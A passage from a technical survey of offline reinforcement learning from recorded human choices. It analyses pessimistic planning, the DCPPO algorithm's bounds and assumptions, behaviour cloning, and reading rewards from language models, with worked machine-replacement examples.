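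In the two-period machine example with γ = 1, the manager follows the best plan in 47 percent of trajectories, so its coverage constant C(π*) is 1/0.47, or 2.1. Keeping the worn machine twice has the largest coverage constant of any policy, 7.0, because the manager does so in only 14 percent of trajectories.

The pessimism bound needs only the smaller number because its penalties are summed along the best policy's path. With a count-based penalty β/√N, the log has about n·d_h^b(s, a) observations of each pair, which is at least n·d_h^π*(s, a)/C(π*). The expected penalty at one step is then at most

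β √(C(π*)/n) Σ_s √(d_h^π*(s)) ≤ β √(C(π*)·|S|/n).

The second inequality holds because the square roots of |S| probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at most √|S|. Over H steps, the suboptimality is at most 2βH√(C(π*)·|S|/n). This bound does not depend on how often the manager kept a worn machine twice.

We can't check C(π*) directly because it depends on the best policy, which we don't know. But the same proof works with any other policy in place of the best one, so the learned policy does nearly as well as every policy that the log covers. Many logs therefore let us improve on the behaviour policy even when they don't cover the best one. For example, if a workshop uses two methods equally often and has never tried a third, better one, we can still learn which of the two is better and use it every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that without coverage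 of the best policy, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the behaviour policy, which may be true in the worst case.

### When coverage and a correct model are not enough

These results are strongest for problems small enough to treat each state separately. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which first estimate the dynamics and rewards are statistically optimal for these problems, even with little data, but that equally sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings. With millions of states, we need a class of value functions that generalises between them, and the amount of data needed should depend on the richness of that class rather than on the number of states, |S|.

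Good coverage and a class containing the true value function do not guarantee that a good policy can be learned from few observations, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their construction has two actions, a coverage constant of at most 16 for every policy, and a class of just two functions, which include the true action values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs on the order of |S|^(1/3) observations to find a good policy, where |S| is the number of states.

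The difficulty comes from too much coverage, because the log mixes states that no policy can reach with reachable ones, and there are too many states for the learner to tell them apart. A log of someone's actual behaviour has no unreachable states, but Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for data generated by real policies, in which the required sample size is either polynomial in |S| or exponential in the coverage constant or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

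The standard fix is to assume the completeness condition from the previous section, which is enough if the data also cover every policy. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer function class can violate completeness more badly, so an analyst can't make the assumption safer by choosing a bigger network.

Even with completeness, single-policy coverage does not guarantee that a good policy can be learned from few observations. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem in which the first action leads to one of two branches, each offering a final reward of 1. The recorded person always takes the action that earns the reward on one branch and never does on the other. Even given that both branches are worth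 1, the learner must work out which first action leads to the branch where the record shows how to earn the reward. There are too many intermediate states for the record to connect the first action to the ending, and the only other clue is a difference of Δ in the first reward. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least on the order of (1/ε)·min(√|S|, 1/Δ²) observations.

An accurate value function is not always enough to choose a safe policy. Liu and colleagues show that this problem becomes manageable if the best action is clearly better than the second best in every state, or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem with a linear assumption, under which the Bellman update of every function, including the pessimistic estimates, is linear in the features. This assumption is much stronger than completeness for a single function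 class.

Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to logs of separate transitions. Whole trajectories contain more information because they connect early actions to late outcomes. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that trajectories are enough to evaluate a given policy if coverage is good and every policy's action values are linear in known features. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes as open whether they are also enough to learn a policy when the log covers only one good policy, though its author suspects that they are. If we know only that the class contains the best policy's values, Liu and colleagues' construction shows that trajectory data is still not enough unless the horizon is short or the gap Δ is large.

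### What a softmax person leaves in the log

Someone who follows the softmax rule takes every action sometimes. Li and colleagues assume that the action values lie between 0 and H. The numerator in the softmax formula is then at least 1 and the denominator at most |A|e^H, so every action has probability at least

1/(|A|e^H).

Every policy therefore has some coverage, but the minimum probability of each action is very low, about one in 44,000 with two actions and H = 10. When we compare the probability of the same path under two policies, the dynamics cancel and the ratios of the action probabilities multiply across steps. C(π) is therefore at most (|A|e^H)^H, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶ in this example.

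Most problems are far better than that, because different paths often lead back to the same state, as when a manager replaces a machine. If we extend the machine example to any number of periods, each combination of state and action still occurs in at least 9 percent of trajectories in every period after the first, so no policy has a coverage constant above about 11.

The best policy also has an advantage if the person values actions roughly as the planner does. A person who chooses by softmax takes their favourite action with probability at least 1/|A|. If the favourite is always the best action, C(π*) is at most |A|^H, or 1,024 for ten choices between two actions. C(π*) is much smaller if the person seldom takes any other action.

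This creates a trade-off between covering the best policy and measuring the alternatives. Suppose the better of two actions is ahead by the same amount, in shock units, at each of ten steps. The last column gives the standard error of this gap, estimated from 1,000 choices in one state, as a percentage of the gap.

| Gap | Worse action chosen | Best action at all ten steps | Relative error in gap |
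|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 94% | 8% |
| 2.5 | 7.6% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.9% | 13% |

A near-rational person with a gap of 5 takes the worse action only about 7 times in 1,000, so their record covers the best policy almost perfectly but has little data on the worse action. At a gap of 10, there is a 96 percent chance that 1,000 choices would never include the worse action, and we could then conclude only that the gap is large. A noisy person gives us plenty of data on both actions but rarely follows the best plan from start to finish. Too much noise also makes the gap harder to measure, because the choices are close to coin flips. The relative error in the estimated gap is lowest when the person takes the worse action about 8 percent of the time.

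When rewards are recorded, near-rational behaviour makes learning easier. For one-step problems with at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy by the order of √(|S|(C(π*) − 1)/n) + |S|/n, up to logarithms. As C(π*) approaches 1, the first term vanishes and the bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. We don't need to know how bad the other actions are, provided that the penalty keeps the learned policy from choosing them.

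When the record contains choices but no rewards, rare actions matter more, because we infer rewards from how often people choose each action. Suppose an action brings a loss of 5 now and benefits worth 8 later. A wholly short-sighted person would take it in 0.67 percent of choices, although it is the best action for a patient planner. The coverage constant for the planner's best policy is then at least 149. In a log of 100 such choices, there is a 51 percent chance that the action never appears, in which case we could not tell a loss of 5, which the later benefits outweigh, from a loss of 50.

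## How good is a policy learned from dynamic choices guaranteed to be?

Pessimistic value iteration works if its penalty is at least as large as the error in every one-step estimate. When the log includes rewards, that error comes only from fitting regressions to a finite sample. If the log contains only choices, the planner has to use inferred rewards, so the penalty must also cover the errors in those rewards. Li and colleagues constructed such a penalty and used it to bound the suboptimality of the learned policy. To their knowledge, this bound was the first theoretical guarantee for learning a policy offline from dynamic discrete choices.

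The algorithm is called Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization (DCPPO). The log contains n trajectories of H steps each, all from one person and all starting in the same state. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, measured in units of the shocks. The person follows the softmax rule with discount factor γ and values a state by the average of its action values, like someone who expects to make mistakes. The planner does not discount future rewards.

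### The three stages

The first stage estimates the person's action values at each step h by maximum likelihood. It picks the function Q that maximises

(1/n) Σ_i [Q(s_i, a_i) − log Σ_b exp(Q(s_i, b))],

where s_i and a_i are the state and action at step h of trajectory i. The term in brackets is the log of the softmax probability of the recorded action. Choices reveal only the differences between action values, so Li and colleagues fix the level by setting Q(s, a₀) = 0 in every state for one action a₀. If the action values are linear in d known features φ(s, a), this stage is a logistic regression. The result Q̂ gives estimated choice probabilities π̂ through the softmax rule, and estimated state values V̂(s) = Σ_a π̂(a | s) Q̂(s, a).

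The second stage uses the Bellman equation to get the reward. Since the reward is the action value minus the discounted worth of the next state, DCPPO regresses that difference on the features:

ŵ_h = (Λ_h + λI)⁻¹ Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) [Q̂_h(s_i, a_i) − γV̂_{h+1}(s′_i)], with Λ_h = Σ_i φ(s_i, a_i) φ(s_i, a_i)ᵀ.

The estimated reward is r̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·ŵ_h, where ŵ_h comes from a ridge regression in which λ keeps the coefficients from becoming too large. The regression avoids the double-sampling bias because V̂ is fixed before the regression starts.

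The third stage is Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration, with r̂ in place of recorded rewards. The penalty has the same form as before,

Γ_h(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ (Λ_h + λI)⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

but β is now of order |A|dHe^H instead of dH, up to logarithms.

### The error at each stage

In the first stage, Li and colleagues bound the squared total error in the choice probabilities, averaged over the recorded states:

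average of (Σ_a |π̂(a | s) − π_b(a | s)|)² ≤ constant × log(H·N/δ) / n.

Here π_b is the behaviour policy and N is the covering number of the model class at distance 1/n. For linear models, log N is about d log n. This bound needs no assumption about coverage, because it concerns only the states the person visited. The corresponding bound for action values is larger by a factor of H²|A|²e^(2H).

The reward bound holds for every state and action, including those missing from the log. With λ = 1,

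|r̂_h(s, a) − r_h(s, a)| ≤ √(φᵀ(Λ_h + I)⁻¹φ) × constant × (1 + γ)|A|dHe^H √log(nH/δ).

The square root is large for features that the log covers poorly. A bound that holds everywhere requires assuming that rewards are linear in the features.

The theorem for the learned policy adds two more assumptions. The expected value of any function of the next state must be linear in the features, and the log must cover the best policy π*:

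Λ_h ⪰ c† · n · E_π*[φφᵀ], with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

This condition means that, in every direction of the feature space, the log contains at least a fraction c† of the information that n trajectories from the best policy would provide on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, we then have

suboptimality ≤ c(1 + γ)|A| d^(3/2) H² e^H √(log(dHn/δ) / n).

The constant c includes 1/√c†. If each state-action pair has its own feature, c† is roughly 1/C(π*), where C(π*) is the coverage constant from the previous section. Li and colleagues treat c† as an absolute constant, but for a noisy person who rarely follows the best plan all the way through, it could shrink quickly as the horizon grows. The bound for observed rewards contains the same hidden factor, so this does not affect a comparison between the two bounds.

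### How the proof works

The maximum-likelihood estimate fits the recorded choices at least as well as the true action values do. With enough data, a function whose choice probabilities are far from the true ones is very unlikely to fit that well, which gives the first bound.

The next step turns probabilities into action values. Since both Q̂ and the true Q are zero for the reference action,

Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a) = log(π̂(a | s) / π_b(a | s)) − log(π̂(a₀ | s) / π_b(a₀ | s)).

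A small error in a probability p changes its logarithm by the error divided by p. Since no choice probability is below 1/(|A|e^H), taking the logarithm multiplies the error by at most about |A|e^H. A workshop version of the paper leaves |A| out of its linear bounds, but the smallest possible probability depends on the number of actions.

Putting the Bellman equation into the second stage splits the reward error into four parts: the error in Q̂, γ times the error in V̂, γ times the sampling noise in the recorded next states, and the shrinkage caused by λ. Each part is at most √(φᵀ(Λ + λI)⁻¹φ) times some number. The planner's regression error has a bound of the same form, so a single penalty can cover both errors.

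By the basic theorem on pessimism, the suboptimality is then at most twice the sum of the expected penalties along the best policy's path. The coverage condition limits the expected square root at each step to at most √(d/(c†n)). Multiplying by 2β and summing over the H steps gives the final bound, 2βH√(d/(c†n)).

We can trace the remaining factors through these steps:

- The factor 1 + γ appears because the reward is a difference between Q and γ times the next state's value, and both contain errors.
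- One factor of H allows for the range of the values, and the other comes from adding up H penalties.
- Of the three factors of √d, the first reflects the richness of the model class in the logistic regression. The second comes from spreading its errors over the d features of the reward regression, and the third from the d directions the best policy may visit. If it visits only r of them, d^(3/2) becomes d√r.

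### Does it almost match learning with observed rewards?

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that DCPPO "almost matches" classical pessimistic offline learning in its dependence on distribution shift and dimension. This is fair for a fixed horizon, since both bounds shrink like 1/√n and both require the log to cover only the best policy. But they later call |A|e^H a constant factor, which is true only if H is fixed.

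For comparison, the paper cites a rate of dH²/√n when rewards are observed. The table lists the number of trajectories needed to reduce each bound to 0.5, with |A| = 2, d = 4, γ = 1, and all unspecified constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Steps | Recorded choices | Observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁴ | 64 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 1,024 |
| 5 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁴ |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁵ |

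With five steps, learning from recorded choices needs 1.4 million times as many trajectories as learning from observed rewards. This ratio is the product of e^(2H), which is about 22,000, and a factor of 64 from squaring 1 + γ, |A| and an extra √d. The comparison is slightly unfair to DCPPO, because the bound that Jin and colleagues proved for essentially the same planner under the same kind of coverage also contains d^(3/2). Under that bound, learning from observed rewards needs 160,000 trajectories, and the ratio falls to about 350,000.

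These numbers are upper bounds with made-up constants. They don't measure how much data the method needs, and Li and colleagues report no experiments that do. The two-period machine has two actions and four state-action pairs, so it roughly matches the second row of the table, where the bound is 3.6 million trajectories. But with only 100 machines in each situation, the estimated advantage of replacing first was 1 with a standard error of 0.24, which is precise enough to pick the right plan almost every time.

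The large factor also affects the algorithm, because β is part of the penalty. If each state-action pair has its own feature and occurs N times at a given step, the penalty is about β/√N. With five steps, the numbers above, and the constant again set to 1, β is about 5,900. The penalty then exceeds 5, the largest possible return, unless N is above 1.4 million. With fewer occurrences of each pair, DCPPO would clip every value to zero and have no basis for choosing between actions. An analyst could use a smaller β and might get a good policy, but the theorem would no longer apply.

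### Where the exponential comes from

With two actions, the probability p of choosing the better one is a logistic function of the gap x between their values, p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small error in the probability changes the inferred gap by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This factor is 4 at a gap of 0, about 150 at a gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 10, the person takes the worse action about 4.5 times in 100,000 choices, and overestimating that rate by one in 100,000 lowers the inferred gap by about 0.2.

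With ten rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can reach 10, so the horizon appears in the exponent. Li and colleagues note that a similar exponential factor arises in bandit problems with logistic models, and leave open whether it can be improved.

Part of it seems to come from the proof. The frequency of a rare action varies less from log to log than that of a common one. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and multiplying this by the inverse slope gives 1/√(np(1 − p)). At a gap of 10, the standard error of the inferred gap is therefore about 148/√n, rather than 22,000/√n. The published proof loses this advantage because it bounds the total error in all the choice probabilities, then multiplies that bound by the worst-case factor.

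An earlier line of the same proof offers a way to keep the advantage. Before bounding the total error, Li and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance, Σ_a (√π̂(a | s) − √π_b(a | s))². If both probabilities are at least p_min, then

|log π̂ − log π_b| ≤ 2 |√π̂ − √π_b| / √p_min.

With p_min = 1/(|A|e^H), the multiplier is of order √(|A|e^H) instead of |A|e^H. In the five-step example, this would reduce the requirement from 5.6 × 10¹⁰ to about 1.9 × 10⁸ trajectories. This improvement is calculated from their proof and is not a published theorem, and the multiplier still contains a factor of e^(H/2).

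The factor can also be much smaller for a particular person or problem. The action values in the softmax rule are discounted, so they cannot exceed 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1). For γ = 0.5, this sum is below 2 for any horizon. If we restrict the model class to that range, the factor e^H drops to at most e², about 7.4. For someone with γ = 0, the factor is e.

Even with γ = 1, the gap between actions may stay small because people can undo the effects of a choice. If we extend the machine example to any number of periods, the manager still takes each action at least 31 percent of the time in either state, so taking logarithms of the probabilities multiplies small errors by at most 3.2. The theorem allows for a multiplier of 44,000 at ten periods because it uses only the largest possible total reward.

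On the other hand, the limit of 1 on each reward is restrictive. We cannot rescale larger rewards to fit it, because they are measured relative to the spread of the shocks. If rewards can be as large as R shock units, the exponent becomes RH. In Rust's estimates for the newer buses, a new engine cost Zurcher 11.7 shock units. With R = 11.7, e^(RH) is about 120,000 for a single step.

### An action that is always worth nothing

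To recover rewards from choices, we need outside knowledge of one reward in every state. DCPPO instead assumes that the action value of a₀ is zero in every state, which is a much stronger condition. By the Bellman equation,

0 = Q_h(s, a₀) = r_h(s, a₀) + γ E[V_{h+1}(s′) | s, a₀].

Rewards are never negative here, so both terms on the right must be zero. If γ is above 0, the expected value of the next state must therefore be zero. A person who chooses by softmax takes every action with positive probability, so this is possible only if the person can never collect another reward after a₀, whatever they do.

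The linear version goes further by also assuming φ(s, a₀) = 0. The assumption about the dynamics states that for every function V of the next state, with values between 0 and H − h, there is a vector u such that

E[V(s′) | s, a] = φ(s, a)·u.

For a₀, the right-hand side is zero whatever u is. Let V equal 1 in every state, which the assumption allows at every step before the last. If a₀ leads to a next state, the left-hand side is then 1. The two assumptions therefore contradict each other unless a₀ ends the episode. This holds even for γ = 0.

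Some choices, such as closing a firm or leaving a study, end the process and may be worth nothing afterwards. Zurcher had no such option, because both maintenance and replacement left him with a bus to look after the next month. The literal assumptions also exclude the standard way of giving each state-action pair its own feature, because such a feature is never zero, although Li and colleagues mention that setup as an example of their linear class.

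Li and colleagues also state that the condition on a₀ does not affect the rest of their analysis. They mention other ways to fix the level, such as constraints on the parameters or on utility, but do not derive bounds for them. The condition also appears in the workshop version, and they have posted no revision since 3 July 2023.

### Can we treat the condition as a normalisation?

Suppose a₀ does not end the episode, and we set its action value to zero merely to fix the level. We have then subtracted Q_h(s, a₀) from every action value in state s. This is potential shaping with Φ_h(s) = −Q_h(s, a₀). With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible version of the second stage would recover the shaped reward

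r̃_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) − Q_h(s, a₀) + γ E[Q_{h+1}(s′, a₀) | s, a].

The planner in DCPPO does not discount. If the person does not discount either, the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. If γ is below 1, however, each policy's return changes by

−Q_1(s_1, a₀) − (1 − γ) E[Q_2(s_2, a₀) + … + Q_H(s_H, a₀)].

The planner would then undervalue policies that visit states where the reference action is worth a lot.

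The two-period machine illustrates the effect when we set the value of keeping to zero. In period 2, keeping a fresh machine is really worth 1 and keeping a worn one is worth 0, so the normalisation lowers the rewards for a fresh machine in that period by 1. It raises the reward for replacing the worn machine in period 1 by only γ. Apart from a constant that all plans share, the estimated return is 0.2 + γ for replacing and then keeping, and 0.2 for keeping and then replacing. Replacing first therefore appears better by γ, when its true advantage is 1. If the manager is wholly short-sighted (γ = 0), the two plans look equally good, however long the log is.

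If we set the value of replacing to zero instead, the comparison is correct for every γ, because replacing in period 2 is worth 0.2 in both states. So the learned policy can depend on which action we choose as a₀.

Even when the normalisation is harmless, the proof needs changes. Shaped values can be negative, so DCPPO would have to clip them to a different range. The features for a₀ also need to be nonzero so that they can describe the transitions that follow it. We could use the differences φ(s, a) − φ(s, a₀) in the logistic regression and keep the original features for the dynamics. But the shaped reward contains Q_h(s, a₀), which depends only on the state and may not be linear in φ(s, a), so we would need a richer class of rewards.

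A better repair is to assume that we know the reward of a₀ and work backwards from the last step, as we did for the machine, using a regression to estimate the worth of what follows a₀. This gives the correct level at every step without requiring a₀ to end the process. But it adds a regression error at each step, and Li and colleagues' theorem has no term for that error. The log would also need records of what happens after a₀ in the states that matter, and there may be few of these if people rarely take a₀.

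### A known discount factor

DCPPO also treats γ as known and uses it in the second stage. If the analyst uses γ̂ instead of the true γ, the estimated reward is off by

(γ − γ̂) E[V_{h+1}(s′) | s, a]

even with unlimited data.

Pessimism does not protect against this mistake, because the penalty accounts only for sampling error. As the log grows, the penalty shrinks and eventually becomes smaller than the error in the reward. A planner could run DCPPO with several discount factors and see whether the recommended actions change. A single guarantee covering the whole range of discount factors would require a penalty that does not shrink to zero.

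### Beyond linear models

Li and colleagues extend the theorem to kernel methods, which replace a fixed list of features with a measure K(z, z′) of how similar two state-action pairs are. The three stages become kernel logistic regression, kernel ridge regression and pessimistic planning with the penalty

Γ(z) = β λ^(−1/2) √(K(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(z)).

Here k(z) lists the similarities between z and the recorded pairs, and the matrix K contains the similarities among those pairs. The penalty is small when the log contains many pairs similar to z. This part of the analysis assumes γ = 1 for simplicity.

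The effective number of features depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the kernel decrease. If only μ of them are nonzero, the problem is much like a linear one with μ features. If they decrease exponentially, the bound is larger only by logarithmic factors. In both cases, the bound shrinks like 1/√n when the person behaves nearly like the best policy, and it still contains the factor |A|e^H.

For rougher functions, the eigenvalues may decrease only like j^(−μ), where j is their rank. The bound then shrinks like n^(κ−1/2), with

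κ = (d + 1)/(2(μ + d)) + 1/(μ(1 − 2τ) − 1).

Here d is the number of variables that describe a state-action pair, and τ is a number between 0 and 1/2 that allows for large eigenfunctions. With d = 4 and τ = 0, the rate is about n^(−0.34) for μ = 20 and n^(−0.05) for μ = 6. At the slower rate, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data. For μ = 5, κ exceeds 1/2 and the bound grows with n. A flexible model may still learn well in such cases, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

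### Later results

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists DCPPO's linear and kernel bounds, including their exponential factor. Several later papers prove guarantees for learning from recorded actions, but they bound other quantities.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) estimates the set of rewards under which the recorded policy is close to optimal. Its error is of order √(|S||A|/N), plus terms for the tolerance and for cutting off the horizon, with no factor like e^H. The method does not need to use the frequency of rare choices to estimate how strongly the person preferred one action to another. The paper names a 2023 study by Zeng and co-authors as the only other one with an optimality guarantee for discounted offline inverse reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also cite that study,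 so their claim to be first is safest read narrowly, as a claim about the planner's loss when the log covers only the best policy.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) also estimates a set of rewards that could explain an expert's behaviour, and proves that a polynomial number of samples is enough. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) shows that about 1/ε⁴ samples are enough to recover a reward whose best policy is within ε of the expert's choice probabilities. This guarantees imitation of the expert, but it doesn't bound the loss of a planner who is more patient than the expert or wants to remove the expert's mistakes.

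For the dynamic discrete choice model itself, Kang and colleagues bound the average error in the action values, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives large-sample confidence intervals for policy values. Neither result is a finite-sample bound on suboptimality. A bound on the reward error at every state and action would give one, because we could add it to the penalty in DCPPO's third stage, but a bound on the average error over recorded choices is not enough.

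The closest lower bound is in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024). The proof constructs problems that differ only in how often a suboptimal expert takes a rare action, so a learner needs enough data to measure that frequency. However, the bound concerns the set of possible rewards and does not use the softmax model. A planner may not need to know a rare action's value if pessimism rules out that action.

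None of these papers improves DCPPO's exponential factor or proves that learning a good policy from softmax choices requires exponentially many trajectories, though other papers may. Some exponential dependence is unavoidable when estimating the action values themselves. If two actions' values differ by H, the standard error of the estimated gap is about e^(H/2)/√n, even for the best unbiased method in large samples. It is still unclear whether choosing a good policy requires that much data.

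## Is the learned policy better than a copy of the recorded choices?

The simplest way to use a log is to copy the choices in it. Behaviour cloning does this by fitting a policy that predicts the recorded action from the state, then following that policy. It needs no reward, discount factor or model of the dynamics. DCPPO produces such a copy in its first stage, when it estimates the choice probabilities. Recovering a reward and planning with it is worthwhile only if the resulting policy is better than the copy.

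### How close a copy comes to the person

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) begins with the older analysis. Suppose the person always takes the same action in a given state, and the copy takes a different one in a fraction ε of the states the person visits. Over H steps, the copy makes at least one mistake with probability up to Hε. The first mistake can lead to states missing from the log, where the copy may lose all the remaining reward, which can be as much as H. The expected loss can therefore be of order H²ε, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave a three-state example where it is that large.

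Foster, Block and Misra get a better bound by choosing the policy that maximises the total log-probability of the recorded actions. If the person's policy is among |Π| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's expected return is within

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

of the person's, where R is the largest possible return. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 trajectories, R = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.85.

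The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. The copy loses at most R on a trajectory where it ever disagrees with the person, and nothing on the others. Until the first disagreement, both visit the same states, so the probability of ever disagreeing is the same whether we follow the copy or the person. Maximum likelihood limits this probability directly, without a factor of H.

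The horizon H can still affect the bound through |Π| and through R, which equals H when each reward can be as large as 1. If we fit a separate policy for every step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H, and the bound grows with H² again. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, with returns rescaled to a fixed range, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the copy's loss. The loss did increase with episode length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the expert's network also had to become more complex.

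All of this assumes a person who never varies. For a person who chooses at random, as a softmax person does, the bound becomes

constant × √(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + constant × R log(n) log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here σ² is the sum over steps of the variance of the action values among the person's own choices. It can be as large as H², and the number of trajectories needed then grows with H² even if there are only two candidate policies. Foster, Block and Misra prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case, even one that can ask the expert for advice during training.

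A person who chooses by softmax is far from that worst case. If two actions differ in value by x and the person takes the better one with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)x². This never exceeds 0.44, because the person rarely takes an action that is much worse. So if the person does not discount and the noise consists of mistakes, σ² is at most 0.44H.

In the five-step example used for DCPPO, with two actions and four features per step, about 500 trajectories bring the copy within 0.5 of the person's return, with constants and logarithms again set to 1. DCPPO's bound required 5.6 × 10¹⁰ trajectories to come within 0.5 of the best return. Copying avoids the exponential factor because it doesn't require estimating a value from the frequency of a rare choice.

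But the two guarantees have different targets. Foster, Block and Misra compare the copy with the person's policy, which they allow to be arbitrarily bad.

### How far the person falls short of the best policy

For a softmax person who does not discount, we can bound the remaining gap. In the maximum-entropy model, the person's policy π_b maximises the expected return J plus the expected sum of the entropies of the choices. The best policy π* cannot score higher on that total, and its own entropy is never negative, so

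J(π_b) + E Σ_h H(π_b(· | s_h)) ≥ J(π*).

The entropy of each choice is at most log |A|, so the person falls short of the best return by at most H log |A|, in units of the shocks.

The same bound holds for someone who expects to make mistakes, and it can be tightened when there are only two actions. If the values of the two actions differ by x, the person loses x/(1 + exp(x)) on average at each choice. This is never more than 0.28, so the average loss over H steps is at most 0.28H.

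In the two-period machine example, a manager who starts with a worn machine earns 0.69 on average. The best plan earns 1.2, so the gap is 0.51, below the bound of 2 log 2 = 1.39.

An impatient person can lose more than H log |A|. The wholly short-sighted person described earlier, who almost never accepts a loss of 5 now for later benefits of 8, loses nearly 3 overall. If the benefits come in the next period, this is more than twice the two-step bound. Planning can therefore improve most on the recorded choices when the people who made them were impatient and giving later benefits more weight is correct.

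In the five-step example with γ = 1, a person who makes mistakes gets a return at most 1.4 below the best, so planning can improve on an accurate copy of their choices by at most 1.4. With the same made-up constants, DCPPO's bound on the loss from estimating the reward falls below 1.4 only after about 7 billion trajectories. With less data, the theorem can't establish that planning improves on an accurate copy, although planning may well do so in practice, as it did in the machine example.

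A simpler way to remove the noise is to take the person's most common action in every state. If γ = 1 and the noise consists of mistakes, this is the action with the highest value given how the person will behave later. Always taking it is the improvement step of policy iteration, which Rawat and Rust trace to Howard in 1960, so the new policy earns at least as much as the person on average. The machine manager usually replaces worn machines and keeps fresh ones. Always doing so is the best plan, and we can find it without estimating any reward.

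This shortcut fails when people avoid an option because they expect to make mistakes later. Suppose one action earns 0.8 and ends the task, while the other earns nothing immediately but leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0. The person would choose the reward of 1 only 73 percent of the time, so the second action is worth 0.73 to them and they usually take the first. A planner who makes no mistakes should take the second action and earn 1. Since the person's most common first action is not the best one for this planner, we would have to plan with a recovered reward to find the better action.

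### Is removing the noise an improvement?

The gap of 0.51 counts only the rewards for keeping and replacing. If the shocks are real tastes, the manager also benefits from responding to them. Starting with a worn machine, the manager's own choosing is then worth

log(exp(0.798) + exp(1.571)) = 1.95,

of which 0.69 comes from the rewards and 1.26 from the shocks. The best fixed plan is still worth only 1.2, because it takes the same action whatever the shocks are, and they average zero. Imposing it on the manager would cost 0.75.

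This holds for anyone whose choices follow a softmax model, provided the shocks are real tastes and γ = 1. They could always ignore the shocks and follow the best fixed plan, so being free to respond to the shocks cannot make them worse off on average. The log-sum exceeds the maximum by at most log |A| at each step, so the advantage is at most H log |A|. This bound therefore applies both to the value lost through the noise if it is error and to the value gained from it if it is taste.

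A copy does not benefit from the shocks either. It replaces machines as often as the manager does, but without information about when a spare engine is on the shelf.

| Who chooses | Value if shocks are mistakes | Value if shocks are tastes |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| An exact copy | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| The best fixed plan | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The first column has 0.70 instead of 0.69 because a manager who expects to make mistakes replaces worn machines slightly more often. The plan does better than the copy under both readings of the noise, but it does better than the manager only if the noise is error.

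It may be that only a fraction w of each shock reflects something the manager really cares about. In that case, if the manager's choice probabilities are the same as in the tastes reading, the manager's own choosing is worth 0.69 + 1.26w, which exceeds 1.2 when w is above about 0.41. We can't determine w from recorded choices, so the case for replacing the manager depends on outside evidence about why the choices vary. If they vary because the manager knows things that aren't in the log, recording more of that information would let a planner respond to it too. Another option is to offer the plan as advice that the manager can override.

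### When conditions change

A recovered reward is also useful if the dynamics change. Suppose that, with better servicing, a worn machine becomes fresh by the next period if the manager keeps it, while poor parts leave half of all replaced machines worn. Under the true rewards, keeping a worn machine and then keeping the fresh one now returns 1, while replacing it first returns 0.8 on average. The copy would still replace worn machines 68 percent of the time, because it contains no information about why the manager did so.

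Because the dynamics have changed, we can no longer use the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward. Doing so here gives the wrong answer, with −1.52 for keeping first and −0.86 for replacing first. We need the actual reward, which requires outside knowledge such as the reward of a reference action.

The Danish car-tax study used estimated preferences in this way. According to Rawat and Rust, it found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

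### Reading a reward from a language model

Large language models also copy recorded human choices. Their basic training maximises the log-probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) in human text, which is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose reading a reward from such a model without further training.

The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics simply add that token to the text. A language model gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. Li, Xu and colleagues treat the scores as action values and use the soft Bellman equation to get a reward. With a noise scale of 1, it is

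r̂(s, a) = log π̂(a | s) + V̂(s) − V̂(s′),

where π̂ is the model's policy and V̂ is the log-sum of its scores. This is potential shaping of log π̂, so over a whole response only the state value at the prompt remains, and it is the same for every response. The total reward therefore ranks responses to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them.

Li, Xu and colleagues accept that the true reward cannot be recovered this way. They assume that human writers follow the softmax rule for some true reward, and let ε be the largest error in the model's log-probabilities. If r̂ is then used to calculate the probability that one response is preferred to another, the result is off by at most Hε/2.

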